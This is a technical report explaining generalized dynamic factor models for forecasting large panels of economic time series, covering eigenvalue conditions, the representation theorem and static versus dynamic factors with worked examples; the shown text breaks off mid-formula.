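# Generalized dynamic factor models for forecasting the common component of a vector of time series

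## Background: many series, few common shocks

The generalized dynamic factor model describes large collections of time series that move partly together, such as the hundreds of monthly indicators for an economy. It treats each series as the sum of a common component, driven by a few shocks that affect the whole collection, and an idiosyncratic component, which is specific or nearly specific to that series. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2000) introduced the model in *The generalized dynamic-factor model* and used it to build an index of economic activity for the European Union. Central banks and statistical offices now routinely use factor models to forecast and to track the business cycle.

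### The forecaster's problem

Economic data sets tend to contain many series observed over a short period. *Returns and Volatilities in High Dimension* (Hallin, 2017) describes a euro-area panel of 447 monthly indicators, including industrial production, prices, money and interest rates, over ten years. The number of series, n, is therefore 447, and the number of observations of each, T, is 120.

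The standard tool for forecasting several series jointly is the vector autoregression, which regresses each series on the recent past of all of them. With n series and one lag, it has n² coefficients, and the one-step errors add n variances and n(n − 1)/2 covariances. For n = 100 this makes 10,000 + 100 + 4,950 = 15,050 unknowns, while ten years of monthly data on 100 series contain only 12,000 numbers. *Dynamic Factor Models* (Barigozzi and Hallin, 2023) gives the same count of unknowns. In the euro-area panel, each equation would have 447 coefficients and only 119 pairs of consecutive months to fit them to, so least squares would not have a unique solution.

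Forecasters have usually responded by discarding most of the data. Stock and Watson observed in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002) that vector autoregressions in macroeconomics typically have fewer than ten variables. The forecast then depends on which variables the forecaster picks. Someone predicting inflation from the state of the real economy, for example, has no obvious way to choose among the unemployment rate, capacity utilization and the gap between actual and potential output.

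A factor model keeps all the series and restricts how they can move together. For series i at time t,

xᵢₜ = χᵢₜ + ξᵢₜ,

where χ is the common component and ξ the idiosyncratic component. There are n common components, but they all depend on the same q common shocks, and q is small. The idiosyncratic components are at most weakly correlated across series. Hallin calls this a "divide and rule" strategy: forecast χ with the help of the whole panel, forecast each ξ from its own past without losing much, and add the two.

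The simplest case shows why a large panel can help. Suppose every series is the same common variable plus its own independent noise, xᵢₜ = φₜ + ψᵢₜ, where φ and each ψ have variance 1. In any one series, half the variance is noise. In the average of 100 series, the noise has variance 0.01, so the average is very nearly φₜ.

Real economies are less tidy than that, though perhaps not by as much as one would guess. In *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, Stock and Watson (2016) estimated a single factor from 58 quarterly series on US real activity and compared it with four aggregates left out of the estimation. After slow trends were removed, the factor accounted for 73% of the variance of four-quarter growth in gross domestic product and 92% of the variance of four-quarter growth in employment.

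### Stationary series, filters and projections

The theory requires each series to be (second-order) stationary, which means that its mean and variance are finite and constant, and that the covariance between its values at two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are. The level of industrial production is not stationary because it grows, but its monthly growth rate is much closer to stationary. Stock and Watson therefore took logarithms and first differences of most of their 215 monthly US series, then rescaled every series to mean zero and variance one. The rest of this report also assumes that every series has mean zero.

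White noise is a stationary series with no correlation between different dates. The autocovariance of a stationary series x at lag k is the covariance between xₜ and xₜ₋ₖ. For example, if u is white noise with variance 1, the series xₜ = uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁ has autocovariance 1.25 at lag 0, 0.5 at lag 1, and zero at every longer lag. A panel of n series has an n by n autocovariance matrix Γₖ at each lag k, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of series i at time t with series j at time t − k. Γ₀ is the ordinary covariance matrix, and the matrices at other lags show which series lead and which follow.

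The lag operator L moves a series back by one period, Lxₜ = xₜ₋₁, so the example above becomes xₜ = (1 + 0.5L)uₜ. An expression such as 1 + 0.5L is a filter, a set of weights on a series at different dates. This filter is one-sided because it uses only present and past values. The centred average (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ + xₜ₊₁)/3 is two-sided, and it can't be computed for the last month of the sample because it needs the next month's value.

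Forecasts in this literature are linear projections. The projection of a variable y on a set of variables z is the weighted sum of the z's that comes closest to y in mean square, given by Cov(y, z) Var(z)⁻¹ z. In the example, the weight for forecasting xₜ₊₁ from xₜ alone is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The forecast error has variance 1.05, compared with 1.25 when the forecast is always zero. If the shock uₜ were observed, the forecast would be 0.5uₜ and the error variance would fall to 1. Recovering the shocks behind the data can therefore improve forecasts, and the gain can be much larger in a large panel than in this example.

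### Principal components

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v that satisfies Av = λv for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. When A is the covariance matrix of a set of series, its eigenvectors give the weights of the principal components. The first principal component has the largest variance among all weighted sums of the series whose squared weights add up to one. Its weights come from the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and its variance is that eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all earlier components.

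For two series, each with variance 1, and covariance 0.8 between them, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.8 and 0.2. The first principal component is the sum of the two series divided by √2, and it accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. One could therefore replace the pair with this single series and lose little information.

Two series can depend on the same shock with one responding a month later, as in x₁ₜ = uₜ and x₂ₜ = uₜ₋₁. They are uncorrelated at any given date. Γ₀ is the identity matrix and both its eigenvalues equal 1, so ordinary principal components offer no dimension reduction, even though the second series is just the first one delayed. The two series are related only through the autocovariances at nonzero lags.

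### The spectral density matrix

The spectral density matrix collects the autocovariances at all lags and rearranges them by frequency. It is their Fourier transform:

Σ(θ) = (1/2π) [Γ₀ + Γ₁ exp(−iθ) + Γ₋₁ exp(iθ) + Γ₂ exp(−2iθ) + Γ₋₂ exp(2iθ) + …]

Here i in an exponent is the imaginary unit, and the frequency θ runs from −π to π. In monthly data, θ = π/12 corresponds to a cycle of 24 months. The rearrangement loses no information, because integrating exp(ikθ)Σ(θ) over all frequencies gives back Γₖ.

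For a single series, Σ(θ) shows how much of the variance comes from slow movements and how much from fast ones. The series uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁ has spectral density (1.25 + cos θ)/2π, which is nine times as high at θ = 0 as at θ = π, so slow movements account for most of the variance.

With several series the entries off the diagonal matter most. For the shock and its delayed copy, the only nonzero covariance between the two series occurs when they are one month apart, and the matrix is

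Σ(θ) = (1/2π) × [ 1, exp(iθ) ; exp(−iθ), 1 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The delay of one period appears as the factor exp(−iθ). This factor has absolute value 1, so it changes the timing of a cycle and leaves its size alone. A month's delay moves a two-year cycle by one twenty-fourth of a full turn. It moves a two-month cycle by half a turn, which reverses its sign.

The determinant of this matrix is proportional to 1 − exp(iθ)exp(−iθ) = 0, so one of its two eigenvalues is zero at every frequency and the other is 1/π. The spectral density matrix therefore has one nonzero eigenvalue, matching the single shock, whereas Γ₀ had two equal eigenvalues for the same pair of series.

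Replacing L with exp(−iθ) turns filtering into multiplication, and a delay is a special case of this rule. If K(L) is a matrix of filters, applying it to the panel x gives a panel with spectral density matrix K(exp(−iθ)) Σ(θ) K(exp(iθ))′, where the prime denotes transposition. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2000), in *Reference Cycles*, use this rule to turn the eigenvectors of Σ(θ) into filters that they can apply to data. The filtered series are the dynamic principal components.

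### Where the model came from

Factor models predate their use in economics. Barigozzi and Hallin (2024), in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak Factor Models*, trace them to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 used unobserved factors such as general ability to explain the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. His observations were separate individuals, so his model had no time dimension.

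Factor models became dynamic with the work of John Geweke (1977) and Sims and Sargent's *Business Cycle Modeling* (1977). Both let each series load on the factors with its own lags, because some economic series respond to a disturbance before others do. Sims and Sargent examined a small system of US series and concluded that two factors could explain 80% or more of the variance of major variables, including unemployment and the growth of industrial production. One factor was associated mainly with the real variables and the other with prices.

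These models were exact, meaning that they required the idiosyncratic components of different series to be uncorrelated at every lag, which is a demanding assumption for a large panel. Hallin points out that if the panel includes two closely related series, such as a series and a filtered version of it, an exact model has to treat whatever they share as common, even if neither is related to the remaining series.

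The exact models also kept n fixed, which limits what a longer sample can do. With a long enough sample, one can estimate the loadings as precisely as one likes, but not the factor at a given date. All the evidence about that factor lies in the n observations from that date, and their idiosyncratic noise averages out only as n grows. Early applications rarely had more than a handful of series, though Danny Quah and Thomas Sargent estimated a 60-variable system in 1993.

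Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild, writing about asset prices in 1983, let the number of series n go to infinity. This allowed them to drop the requirement that idiosyncratic components be uncorrelated and require only that their correlation stay limited as the panel grows. In the resulting approximate model, the common and idiosyncratic parts can be separated exactly only in the limit. Barigozzi and Hallin call this benefit of a large panel a "blessing of dimensionality", in contrast to the curse of dimensionality in vector autoregressions. But the loadings were static, so each series could respond only to the factors' current values, not to their lags, and Chamberlain and Rothschild did not address how to estimate the model.

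The model of 2000 combines the two lines. Forni and colleagues took dynamic loadings from the work of 1977 and weakly correlated idiosyncratic components in a growing panel from that of 1983, and their model includes both predecessors as special cases. The common component becomes

χᵢₜ = bᵢ(L)uₜ,

where uₜ lists the q common shocks at time t and bᵢ(L) lists the q filters with which series i loads them. Conditions on the eigenvalues of the spectral density matrix take over the job that zero correlation did in the exact model.

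### The static method

Around the same time, James Stock and Mark Watson independently developed the static factor model into a forecasting method. Their method is simpler than the generalized model, became more popular, and is the natural benchmark for the generalized model's forecasts.

The static method assumes that r variables, the static factors, determine every common component at time t through their values at time t alone. Lags are still possible, provided there are finitely many of them: if the series respond to a shock at once and one month later, then uₜ and uₜ₋₁ can both serve as static factors. The forecaster estimates the factors by the first r principal components of the panel and then regresses the target variable, h months ahead, on these estimates and on the target's own recent values. The forecast is the fitted equation evaluated at the latest data:

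forecast of y at T + h = α + β(L)F + γ(L)y, with F and y taken up to time T.

F stands for the estimated factors, and α, β and γ are regression coefficients estimated separately for each horizon. The terms in past y capture the predictable part of the idiosyncratic component. In their application, Stock and Watson chose the number of factors, up to a maximum of twelve, using a criterion that penalizes extra coefficients.

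For the common components alone, Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2003), in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, write the same idea compactly. Let S be the r by n matrix whose rows are the first r eigenvectors of Γ₀, and let M be the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. Then

forecast of χₜ₊ₕ = Γₕ S′ M⁻¹ S xₜ, at t = T.

This is the projection formula again. Sxₜ contains the principal components, M contains their variances, and ΓₕS′ contains their covariances with all the series h periods later. In practice, sample estimates replace Γ₀ and Γₕ.

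Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, proved that as the number of series n and the number of periods T grow, at any relative rate, the principal components forecast converges to the forecast based on the true factors and coefficients. The result still holds if the loadings drift slightly over time.

The method does not use information about timing, because the weights S come from Γ₀ only. Forni and colleagues illustrate this with two series, x₁ₜ = uₜ + ξ₁ₜ and x₂ₜ = uₜ₋₁ + ξ₂ₜ, where u is the common shock, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are noise, and all variances equal 1. In the plain average of the two series, the common part and the noise both have variance 1/2, so their ratio is the same as in each series alone. If one first delays x₁ by a month, the average is uₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance 1/2, and the common part has twice the variance of the noise.

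A forecaster using the static method can recover some of this by adding lagged copies of the series to the panel. Stock and Watson tried this, turning 149 series into 298. But the forecaster must choose the number of lags in advance, and no finite number is enough if a shock's effect dies out only gradually.

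## What makes a component common or idiosyncratic

Any series can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so the equation xᵢₜ = χᵢₜ + ξᵢₜ does not define the two components without further conditions on them. Barigozzi and Hallin point out that if the idiosyncratic components of different series can be correlated, one cannot determine the split from a panel of fixed size. Two series with a correlation of 0.8 might share a common shock or have correlated idiosyncratic components, and one cannot tell which from those two series alone. Adding more series helps, because a common shock should continue to appear in them and a local one should not. The generalized model makes this precise through how the dynamic eigenvalues behave as the number of series n grows, where the dynamic eigenvalues are the eigenvalues of the spectral density matrix at each frequency.

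### The eigenvalue conditions

Imagine an endless list of series, of which the panel contains the first n. Adding one more series can raise the largest dynamic eigenvalue, the second largest and so on, or leave them where they are, but it cannot lower them. At any given frequency, each of them therefore either levels off or grows without limit. The model of Forni and colleagues with q common shocks has three conditions:

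- The q-th largest dynamic eigenvalue of the common components tends to infinity with n, at almost every frequency.
- The largest dynamic eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic components stays below a fixed bound, the same for every n and almost every frequency.
- Every common component is uncorrelated with every idiosyncratic component, at all leads and lags.

Since q shocks drive all the common components, the components' spectral density matrix has at most q nonzero eigenvalues. The first condition requires all q eigenvalues to diverge as the number of series grows, so no common shock can affect only a few series.

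"Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of frequencies of total length zero. *Modeling of High-Dimensional Time Series by Generalized Dynamic Factor Models* (Zinner, 2008) gives the example xᵢₜ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁ + ξᵢₜ. The common components have one nonzero eigenvalue, n(2 − 2cos θ)/2π, which grows in proportion to n except at θ = 0, where it is zero for every n. Such cases arise in practice when a forecaster takes first differences of series that were already stationary.

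The second condition permits many kinds of idiosyncratic component, including persistent ones. Suppose each follows ξᵢₜ = 0.9ξᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ, where the e's are white noise with variance 1 and unrelated across series. At frequency zero each component has spectral density 100/2π, a hundred times that of the noise, but the largest eigenvalue is also 100/2π whether the panel has ten series or ten thousand. Some other factor models define the idiosyncratic component as white noise. Hallin and Lippi (2013) observe in *Factor Models in High-Dimensional Time Series* that the common component must then absorb all the predictable movement of every series, including any that no other series shares.

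The idiosyncratic components can also be correlated with each other. Suppose they are white noise with variance 1. Their spectral density matrix is then their covariance matrix divided by 2π, so it is enough to check that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay bounded. If the components are correlated only in pairs, with correlation 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is 1.8 for any number of pairs. Components can still be idiosyncratic even if every one is correlated with every other. If the correlation is 1/2 between neighbours on the list, 1/4 at two steps, 1/8 at three, and so on, the largest eigenvalue stays below 3 however many series there are.

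If correlation does not die out across the panel, the largest eigenvalue grows without bound as series are added. For example, when every pair of series has a correlation of 0.01, that eigenvalue is 1 + 0.01(n − 1), which is 1.99 for 100 series and about 101 for 10,000. This panel therefore contains a common shock, even though nobody could detect a correlation of 0.01 between two series from ten years of monthly data.

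### Why averaging separates the two parts

Let B be the bound on the largest dynamic eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic components. The variance of any weighted sum of these components is then at most 2πB times the sum of the squared weights, even when the weights extend over many dates as well as many series. In the plain average of n series, each weight is 1/n and the squared weights add up to 1/n, so the variance is at most 2πB/n and vanishes as the panel grows. For the pairs with correlation 0.8, the variance of the average is exactly 1.8/n, compared with 1/n for unrelated series, so local correlation raises the variance but does not keep it from vanishing.

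The converse also holds. Forni and Lippi (2001), in the representation theory paper that accompanied the original article, proved that every average of the idiosyncratic components vanishes if and only if their largest dynamic eigenvalue is bounded. An average here is a weighted sum over series and dates in which the sum of the squared weights tends to zero as n grows. If the eigenvalue is unbounded, weights proportional to the leading eigenvector give a sum whose variance stays at 1 even though the sum of the squared weights tends to zero.

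An average of the series can remove a common component, but some other average will keep it. For example, if half the series load on a shock with coefficient 1 and the other half with coefficient −1, the shock cancels in the plain average. It remains if we flip the sign of the series with coefficient −1 before averaging.

### One shock with different loadings

Suppose a single white-noise shock u with variance 1 enters each series with a fixed loading, so that xᵢₜ = bᵢuₜ + ξᵢₜ. The part due to u has one nonzero dynamic eigenvalue, (b₁² + … + bₙ²)/2π, so u is a common shock exactly when the sum of squared loadings grows without limit as n increases. Lippi (2012), in *Infinite-Dimensional Autoregressive Systems and the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, weights series i by bᵢ divided by this sum. The weighted sum of the series is then uₜ plus noise with variance at most 2πB divided by the sum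 of squared loadings, so the noise variance goes to zero if u is common.

| Loadings | Sum of squares, n = 100 | Sum of squares, n = 10,000 | As n → ∞ | Status of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on ten series, 0 on the rest | 10 | 10 | stays at 10 | idiosyncratic |
| 1/i on series i | 1.63 | 1.64 | stays below 1.65 | idiosyncratic |
| 1/√i on series i | 5.2 | 9.8 | no limit | common |
| 0.1 on every series | 1 | 100 | no limit | common |
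| 1 on 5% of the series | 5 | 500 | no limit | common |

A shock that affects only ten series belongs to their idiosyncratic components and makes those components correlated. If the remaining noise in each series is independent with variance 1, the best weighted sum recovers the shock with an error variance of 0.1, and adding another thousand series doesn't reduce it. If series i has loading 1/i, every series responds to the shock, but the responses shrink so fast that the error variance never falls below 0.6.

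Loadings of 1/√i also fade, but more slowly. Their sum of squares rises by about 2.3 each time the panel becomes ten times larger, so the error variance goes to zero, falling from 0.19 at n = 100 to 0.10 at n = 10,000. Shocks whose squared loadings accumulate this slowly are one kind of weak factor. Reordering the series can change how fast the sum grows but not whether it has a finite limit, since the terms are never negative.

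The regional shock in the last row of the table reaches a fixed share of the series, so it is common even though 95% of the panel does not respond to it. Panels often consist of blocks, such as the series for different countries. Barigozzi and Hallin report that Marc Hallin and Roman Liška sorted the common shocks of such panels by the blocks they reach. With three blocks, a shock may reach all three, any two, or only one. All of these shocks are common for the whole panel, as long as each block keeps growing.

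It doesn't matter where a shock originates. Lippi considers a panel in which every series depends on last month's value of one dominant series, as small economies might depend on a large neighbour:

xᵢₜ = αx₀,ₜ₋₁ + uₜ + ξᵢₜ.

The disturbance ξ₀ affects only the dominant series in the month it occurs. A month later it affects all the others with loading α, and the squared loadings add up to about nα². The panel therefore has two common shocks, u and ξ₀.

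In another of Lippi's examples, each industry depends only on the one before it, xᵢₜ = αxᵢ₋₁,ₜ₋₁ + uₜ + ξᵢₜ. With α = 1/2, a disturbance in one industry halves at every step along the chain. The squared loadings on that disturbance add up to 4/3, and u remains the only common shock. Lippi gives general conditions under which links between series in infinite systems of this kind never turn a local disturbance into a common shock.

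### The representation theorem

So far the conditions concern χ and ξ, which nobody observes. The main result of Forni and Lippi replaces them with conditions on the observed panel. Provided the series are stationary and have a spectral density matrix for every n, a decomposition with q common shocks exists if and only if

- the q-th largest dynamic eigenvalue of the observed panel tends to infinity with n at almost every frequency, and
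- the (q + 1)-th stays below a fixed bound.

One direction is short. Because χ and ξ are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, the spectral density matrix of the panel is the sum of theirs. An inequality due to Hermann Weyl then confines the j-th largest eigenvalue of the sum, at each frequency:

λⱼ(χ) ≤ λⱼ(x) ≤ λⱼ(χ) + λ₁(ξ).

For j = q the left-hand side diverges, so the panel's q-th eigenvalue does too. For j = q + 1 the common components contribute zero, so the panel's (q + 1)-th eigenvalue can't exceed the bound on λ₁(ξ).

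The other direction has to construct the common shocks from the data, and Zinner sets out the proof in full. It starts from the first q dynamic principal components of a panel of m series, each rescaled to be white noise with variance 1. One then does the same for a larger panel of n series and projects the old components on the new ones at all leads and lags. At each frequency, the share left unexplained is at most

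λ(q+1) for n series / λ(q) for m series.

If the numerator never exceeds 2 and the denominator has reached 200, the larger panel reproduces at least 99% of the old components. As m grows, the unexplained share goes to zero, and panels of different sizes give practically the same q-dimensional information.

The components themselves need not converge, however. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a component could change sign each time a series is added. Forni and Lippi therefore rotate each new set of components to line up with the previous set, and the rotated sets converge to q mutually uncorrelated white-noise series. They do this separately on different sets of frequencies because the eigenvalue can diverge arbitrarily slowly near an exceptional frequency, such as θ = 0 in the differenced panel above.

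The limits are averages in the sense used earlier, because rescaling divides the weights by the square root of a diverging eigenvalue, so the sum of their squares tends to zero. Another average that was uncorrelated with these q series and whose variance did not vanish would require a (q + 1)-th diverging eigenvalue, but the (q + 1)-th is bounded. The q series therefore account for everything that survives averaging. Projecting xᵢₜ on all their leads and lags gives the common component χᵢₜ. The remainder is the idiosyncratic component ξᵢₜ, whose largest dynamic eigenvalue is no greater than the bound on the panel's (q + 1)-th.

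This argument also suggests estimating the common component by projecting each series on the first q dynamic principal components of the finite panel. The projection converges to χᵢₜ as n grows.

### What is unique and what is not

The components χ and ξ are unique because the set of variables that survive averaging depends only on the panel, and each series has a unique projection on that set. If two forecasters describe the same panel, one with q common shocks and the other with p, and the conditions hold for both descriptions, then p = q and their common components are the same.

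The shocks are a different matter. With q = 2, the series v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 are also uncorrelated white noise with variance 1, and

b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ = [(b₁ + b₂)/√2] v₁ + [(b₁ − b₂)/√2] v₂.

Both sides describe the same common component, so we cannot tell from any amount of data which pair of shocks is the real one. The rotation can also vary with frequency, so even a single shock is not unique. For example, we could call uₜ₋₁ the shock of month t and move all the loadings forward by a month, but a series that responds to u immediately would then load on a future shock. Hallin and Lippi rule out rotations that vary with frequency by defining the shocks at time t as the part of the common components that cannot be predicted from the components' own past. The loadings are then one-sided (they involve no future shocks), and the shocks are unique up to a rotation that is the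 same at every date.

Forecasts of χ are the same for every choice of rotation, but the choice matters to an economist who wants to identify one of the shocks as a monetary policy shock. Lippi notes that this requires further information, usually from economic theory, and that the methods are the same as those for structural vector autoregressions.

### A representation rather than a model

The 2001 theorem assumes a condition on eigenvalues, but Hallin and Lippi showed that the split into common and idiosyncratic components doesn't need one. They consider weighted sums over all series and all dates, past and future, with squared weights that add up to one. In the earlier example of a common variable plus independent noise, xᵢₜ = φₜ + ψᵢₜ with all variances equal to 1, giving each of the n series a weight of 1/√n produces √n φₜ plus noise with variance 1. The variance of this sum is n + 1,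 which grows without bound as n increases, and dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives φₜ in the limit. No such weights make the variance of a sum of the ψ's alone grow, since it is always 1.

They use this contrast as the definition. A variable is common if, up to scale, it is the limit of standardized sums whose variance before standardization grows without bound. A variable constructed from the panel is idiosyncratic if it is uncorrelated with all the common ones. Projecting each series on the common variables gives χ, and the remainder is ξ. This projection always exists and is unique, and it makes χ and ξ uncorrelated at all leads and lags. The construction requires only stationarity and does not use a spectral density.

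Hallin and Lippi conclude that the generalized dynamic factor model is a representation, a way of writing any stationary panel, whereas a statistical model, such as an exact factor model, restricts the data and may be false. *On the Existence of One-Sided Representations for the Generalised Dynamic Factor Model* (2024) describes the decomposition in the same way. Manfred Deistler and two co-authors make a parallel claim in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* (2023) for the static common component, which comes from averaging across series at a single date.

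The claim is correct, but the split can be useless for forecasting. If all the dynamic eigenvalues of a panel are bounded, the common component is zero and the split is just xᵢₜ = 0 + xᵢₜ. The split becomes useful when a small number of shocks drives the common component χ, and that does require assumptions.

One assumption is that q, the number of common shocks, is finite. Hallin and Lippi construct a panel with infinite q by dividing an infinite list of series into infinitely many groups, each containing infinitely many series and having its own shock. All these shocks are common, and new ones keep appearing as the number of series n grows.

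Hallin and Lippi also need to exclude common components that can be predicted without error. In their simplest example, series i is uₜ₊ᵢ₋₁ + ξᵢₜ, so each series runs a month ahead of the one before it. The common component of series 1 next month equals that of series 2 today, and in an infinite panel every future value of a common component is already today's value of another. The eigenvalue conditions hold here with q = 1, but the loadings use future shocks. The 2001 theorem does not rule this out, since the loadings it guarantees may be two-sided. To get one-sided loadings, they also assume that a finite number of unpredictable shocks generates the common components.

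The second example is a common component that contains only frequencies below some cutoff. The first dynamic eigenvalue then diverges below the cutoff and stays bounded above it, so no value of q satisfies the theorem's conditions, although the split into common and idiosyncratic components still exists. Such a component is also perfectly predictable, in this case from its own past. Economic series are unlikely to behave like either example, so excluding these cases matters little.

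Stationarity is the more serious assumption in practice. The theory assumes that autocovariances stay constant over time, but a panel that spans several decades may include changes of policy regime that alter them, even when the series are in growth rates.

### The objection that every panel is finite

All these definitions concern what happens as n tends to infinity, but a forecaster's panel is always finite. Suppose a shock affects ten of 200 observed series, each with loading 1. If the panel were extended indefinitely, the shock would be idiosyncratic if none of the added series responded to it, and common if one in twenty did. The 200 observed series are the same in both cases, so no test on them could distinguish the two cases.

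The sum of squared loadings in a finite panel can also be misleading. The shock with loadings 1/√i is common, but its sum is smaller than that of the idiosyncratic shock, which reaches only ten series, until the panel has more than 12,000 series.

The growth of the eigenvalues as series enter the panel is not a reliable guide either, because the same panel can show different growth patterns depending on the order of the series. Barigozzi and Hallin consider a panel of 240 series with one factor, split into three groups of 80 with loadings of 0.25, 1 and about 1.39. With noise of variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is one plus the sum of squared loadings. If the series enter in increasing order of their loadings, it is 6 after 80 series, 86 after 160 and 241 after all 240, which looks like accelerating growth. In decreasing order it is 156, 236 and 241, which might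 suggest that it will soon level off. If large and small loadings alternate, the growth is close to a straight line.

Hallin and Lippi reply that the objection mistakes the purpose of letting n grow. The limit is meant to give a good and simple approximation to the observed panel, not to predict what series someone may collect in a "cross-sectional future", and one should choose the hypothetical extension accordingly. They use this argument to dismiss the case of infinitely many shocks, since shocks that would only appear in unobserved series can't improve the description of the observed ones. They also point out that a panel is artificial. Someone chose its series because they were expected to carry information about the same thing, such as the business cycle, and it is natural to imagine more series of the same sort.

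Barigozzi and Hallin apply this reasoning to regional shocks. The data don't show how a block's share of the panel would change as n grows, so the analyst has to choose an assumption. If the block makes up 5% of the observed panel, assuming it stays at 5% is likely to give a better approximation than assuming it shrinks to zero. On this view, the shock that reaches ten series out of 200 is common.

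They also argue that each eigenvalue must either stay bounded or grow in proportion to n. Because the order of the series is usually arbitrary, often alphabetical, they assume that the series are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Their derivation relies on each added series raising the largest eigenvalue by the same expected amount, which is not true in general. If the series are unrelated and their variances are random draws between 1 and 2, the largest eigenvalue is the largest variance so far, and its expected increase shrinks with each added series. The conclusion does hold for a single shock. Exchangeable loadings behave like repeated draws from one distribution, so the sum of their squares divided by n converges to the average squared loading, which is positive unless all the loadings are zero. This rules out loadings like 1/√i, as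 well as a shock that affects only ten series however many are added.

Barigozzi and Hallin illustrate eigenvalue growth with FRED-MD, a public data set of 126 monthly US series, from April 1959 to March 2024. They put the series in 100 random orders and find that each of the eight largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix grows roughly linearly as series are added. This is weak evidence that all eight belong to common factors, because in a random order the sum of squared loadings among the first n series grows in proportion to n on average whatever the loadings are, even if only ten of the 126 differ from zero.

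A finite panel can't prove that a shock is common, but it can show a gap between q dynamic eigenvalues that are large for a panel of that size and the rest, which are much smaller. Methods for choosing q are designed to detect this gap. When it is wide, the approximation is good and there is little doubt about the classification. In a borderline case, such as a shock that affects ten of 200 series, a forecaster who treats the shock as idiosyncratic and predicts each ξ from its own past loses any information the other nine series could add. A forecaster who treats it as common must estimate an additional shock from a small part of the panel.

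## Dynamic loadings and static factors

With q common shocks, the common component of series i is a sum of filtered shocks,

χᵢₜ = bᵢ₁(L)u₁ₜ + bᵢ₂(L)u₂ₜ + …,

with one term for each of the q shocks. The eigenvalue conditions put no limit on how far back these filters reach. A static factor model does need a limit of some kind, and most forecasters use static models. It therefore matters when one can rewrite dynamic loadings as static ones, and what the rewriting leaves out when one can't.

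### Stacking the lags

Suppose no filter reaches back more than s months, so that

bᵢⱼ(L) = bᵢⱼ₀ + bᵢⱼ₁L + … + bᵢⱼₛLˢ.

Then χᵢₜ is a weighted sum of the q shocks at s + 1 dates. We can collect these shocks in one list, Fₜ = (uₜ, uₜ₋₁, …, uₜ₋ₛ), where each u contains all q shocks at one date. The r = q(s + 1) entries of Fₜ are the static factors. Every common component at time t depends only on their values at time t, with plain numbers as loadings. For example, four shocks with lags of up to two months give twelve static factors.

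Shocks can have lasting effects even when r is finite. Forni and colleagues apply the filters to q variables fₜ, which can be persistent because they follow a vector autoregression driven by the shocks. With one shock and fₜ = 0.8fₜ₋₁ + uₜ, about half the effect of a shock remains after three months, and it never disappears. If each series loads on fₜ and fₜ₋₁, two static factors are still enough. Forni and colleagues also limit the autoregression to s + 1 lags. The current static factors then include every lag of f needed to forecast its next value, so earlier values of the static factors add nothing to the forecast.

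The static factors are not r separate sources of movement. When Fₜ = (uₜ, uₜ₋₁), the second factor next month equals the first factor today. In general, one obtains Fₜ by applying a matrix of filters K(L) with r rows and q columns to the shocks, so the spectral density matrix of the static factors is

(1/2π) K(exp(−iθ)) K(exp(iθ))′.

A product of an r by q matrix and a q by r matrix has rank at most q. Here the rank is exactly q because the first q rows of K(L) reproduce the shocks. But the covariance matrix of Fₜ has full rank r, so covariances within the same month don't reveal that some factors are delayed copies of others. Principal components obscure this link further because they estimate mixtures of the static factors rather than the individual factors.

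### A panel with two groups

A simple panel shows the difference between q and r, and it will be useful for comparing forecasting methods. Half of the n series respond to a single shock at once and the other half a month later:

xᵢₜ = uₜ + ξᵢₜ for the leading series,

xᵢₜ = uₜ₋₁ + ξᵢₜ for the lagging series.

The shock u and all the ξ's are unrelated white noise with variance 1. There is one shock and one lag, so q = 1 and r = 2. The covariance matrix of the panel has two large eigenvalues, both equal to n/2 + 1, while the spectral density matrix has only one, (n + 1)/2π, at every frequency.

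Every series in this panel is white noise with variance 2, so its own past does not help forecast it. The lagging series can be forecast from the leading ones, because this month's average of the leading series is uₜ plus noise with variance 2/n, and uₜ is next month's common component for every lagging series. With n = 100, the forecast error variance for a lagging series falls from 2 to about 1.02, of which 1 is unpredictable idiosyncratic noise. The leading series remain unpredictable. Forni and colleagues expect that in real panels, too, leading series will make it possible to forecast lagging ones that look unpredictable on their own.

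As in the earlier example with two series, delaying the leading series by a month before averaging would halve the noise variance in the estimate of uₜ₋₁, here from 2/n to 1/n. The delay wouldn't improve the estimate of the newest shock, which has reached only the leading series so far.

### A lag that reaches only one series

Now suppose series 1 is the only lagging series, so that χ₁ₜ = uₜ₋₁ and χᵢₜ = uₜ for all the others. The model still has one common shock and a dynamic eigenvalue of n/2π, and the formula r = q(s + 1) still gives two static factors. But the covariance matrix of the common components has nonzero eigenvalues n − 1 and 1, and only the first grows with n. The lagged shock is not pervasive, meaning its squared loadings have a finite sum.

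Forni and colleagues use this example to show that their conditions on the dynamic eigenvalues do not guarantee r pervasive static factors. For their one-sided forecast, they must also assume that the r-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the common components diverges.

As more series enter the panel, the principal components converge to uₜ, so the static model treats uₜ₋₁ as part of the idiosyncratic component of series 1. How much this harms the forecast depends on the procedure. Predicting the static common and idiosyncratic components separately, each from its own past, gives a forecast of zero for both and an error variance of 2. Regressing next month's value of series 1 on today's estimated factor gives a coefficient of 1 and reduces the error variance to 1. Stock and Watson's static method uses such a regression, so it forecasts series 1 well even though its static factor captures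 none of that series' current common component.

### Infinitely many static factors

The static form fails more thoroughly when series differ in how quickly they recover from a shock. Take one common shock and let

χᵢₜ = cᵢuₜ/(1 − dᵢL) = cᵢ(uₜ + dᵢuₜ₋₁ + dᵢ²uₜ₋₂ + …),

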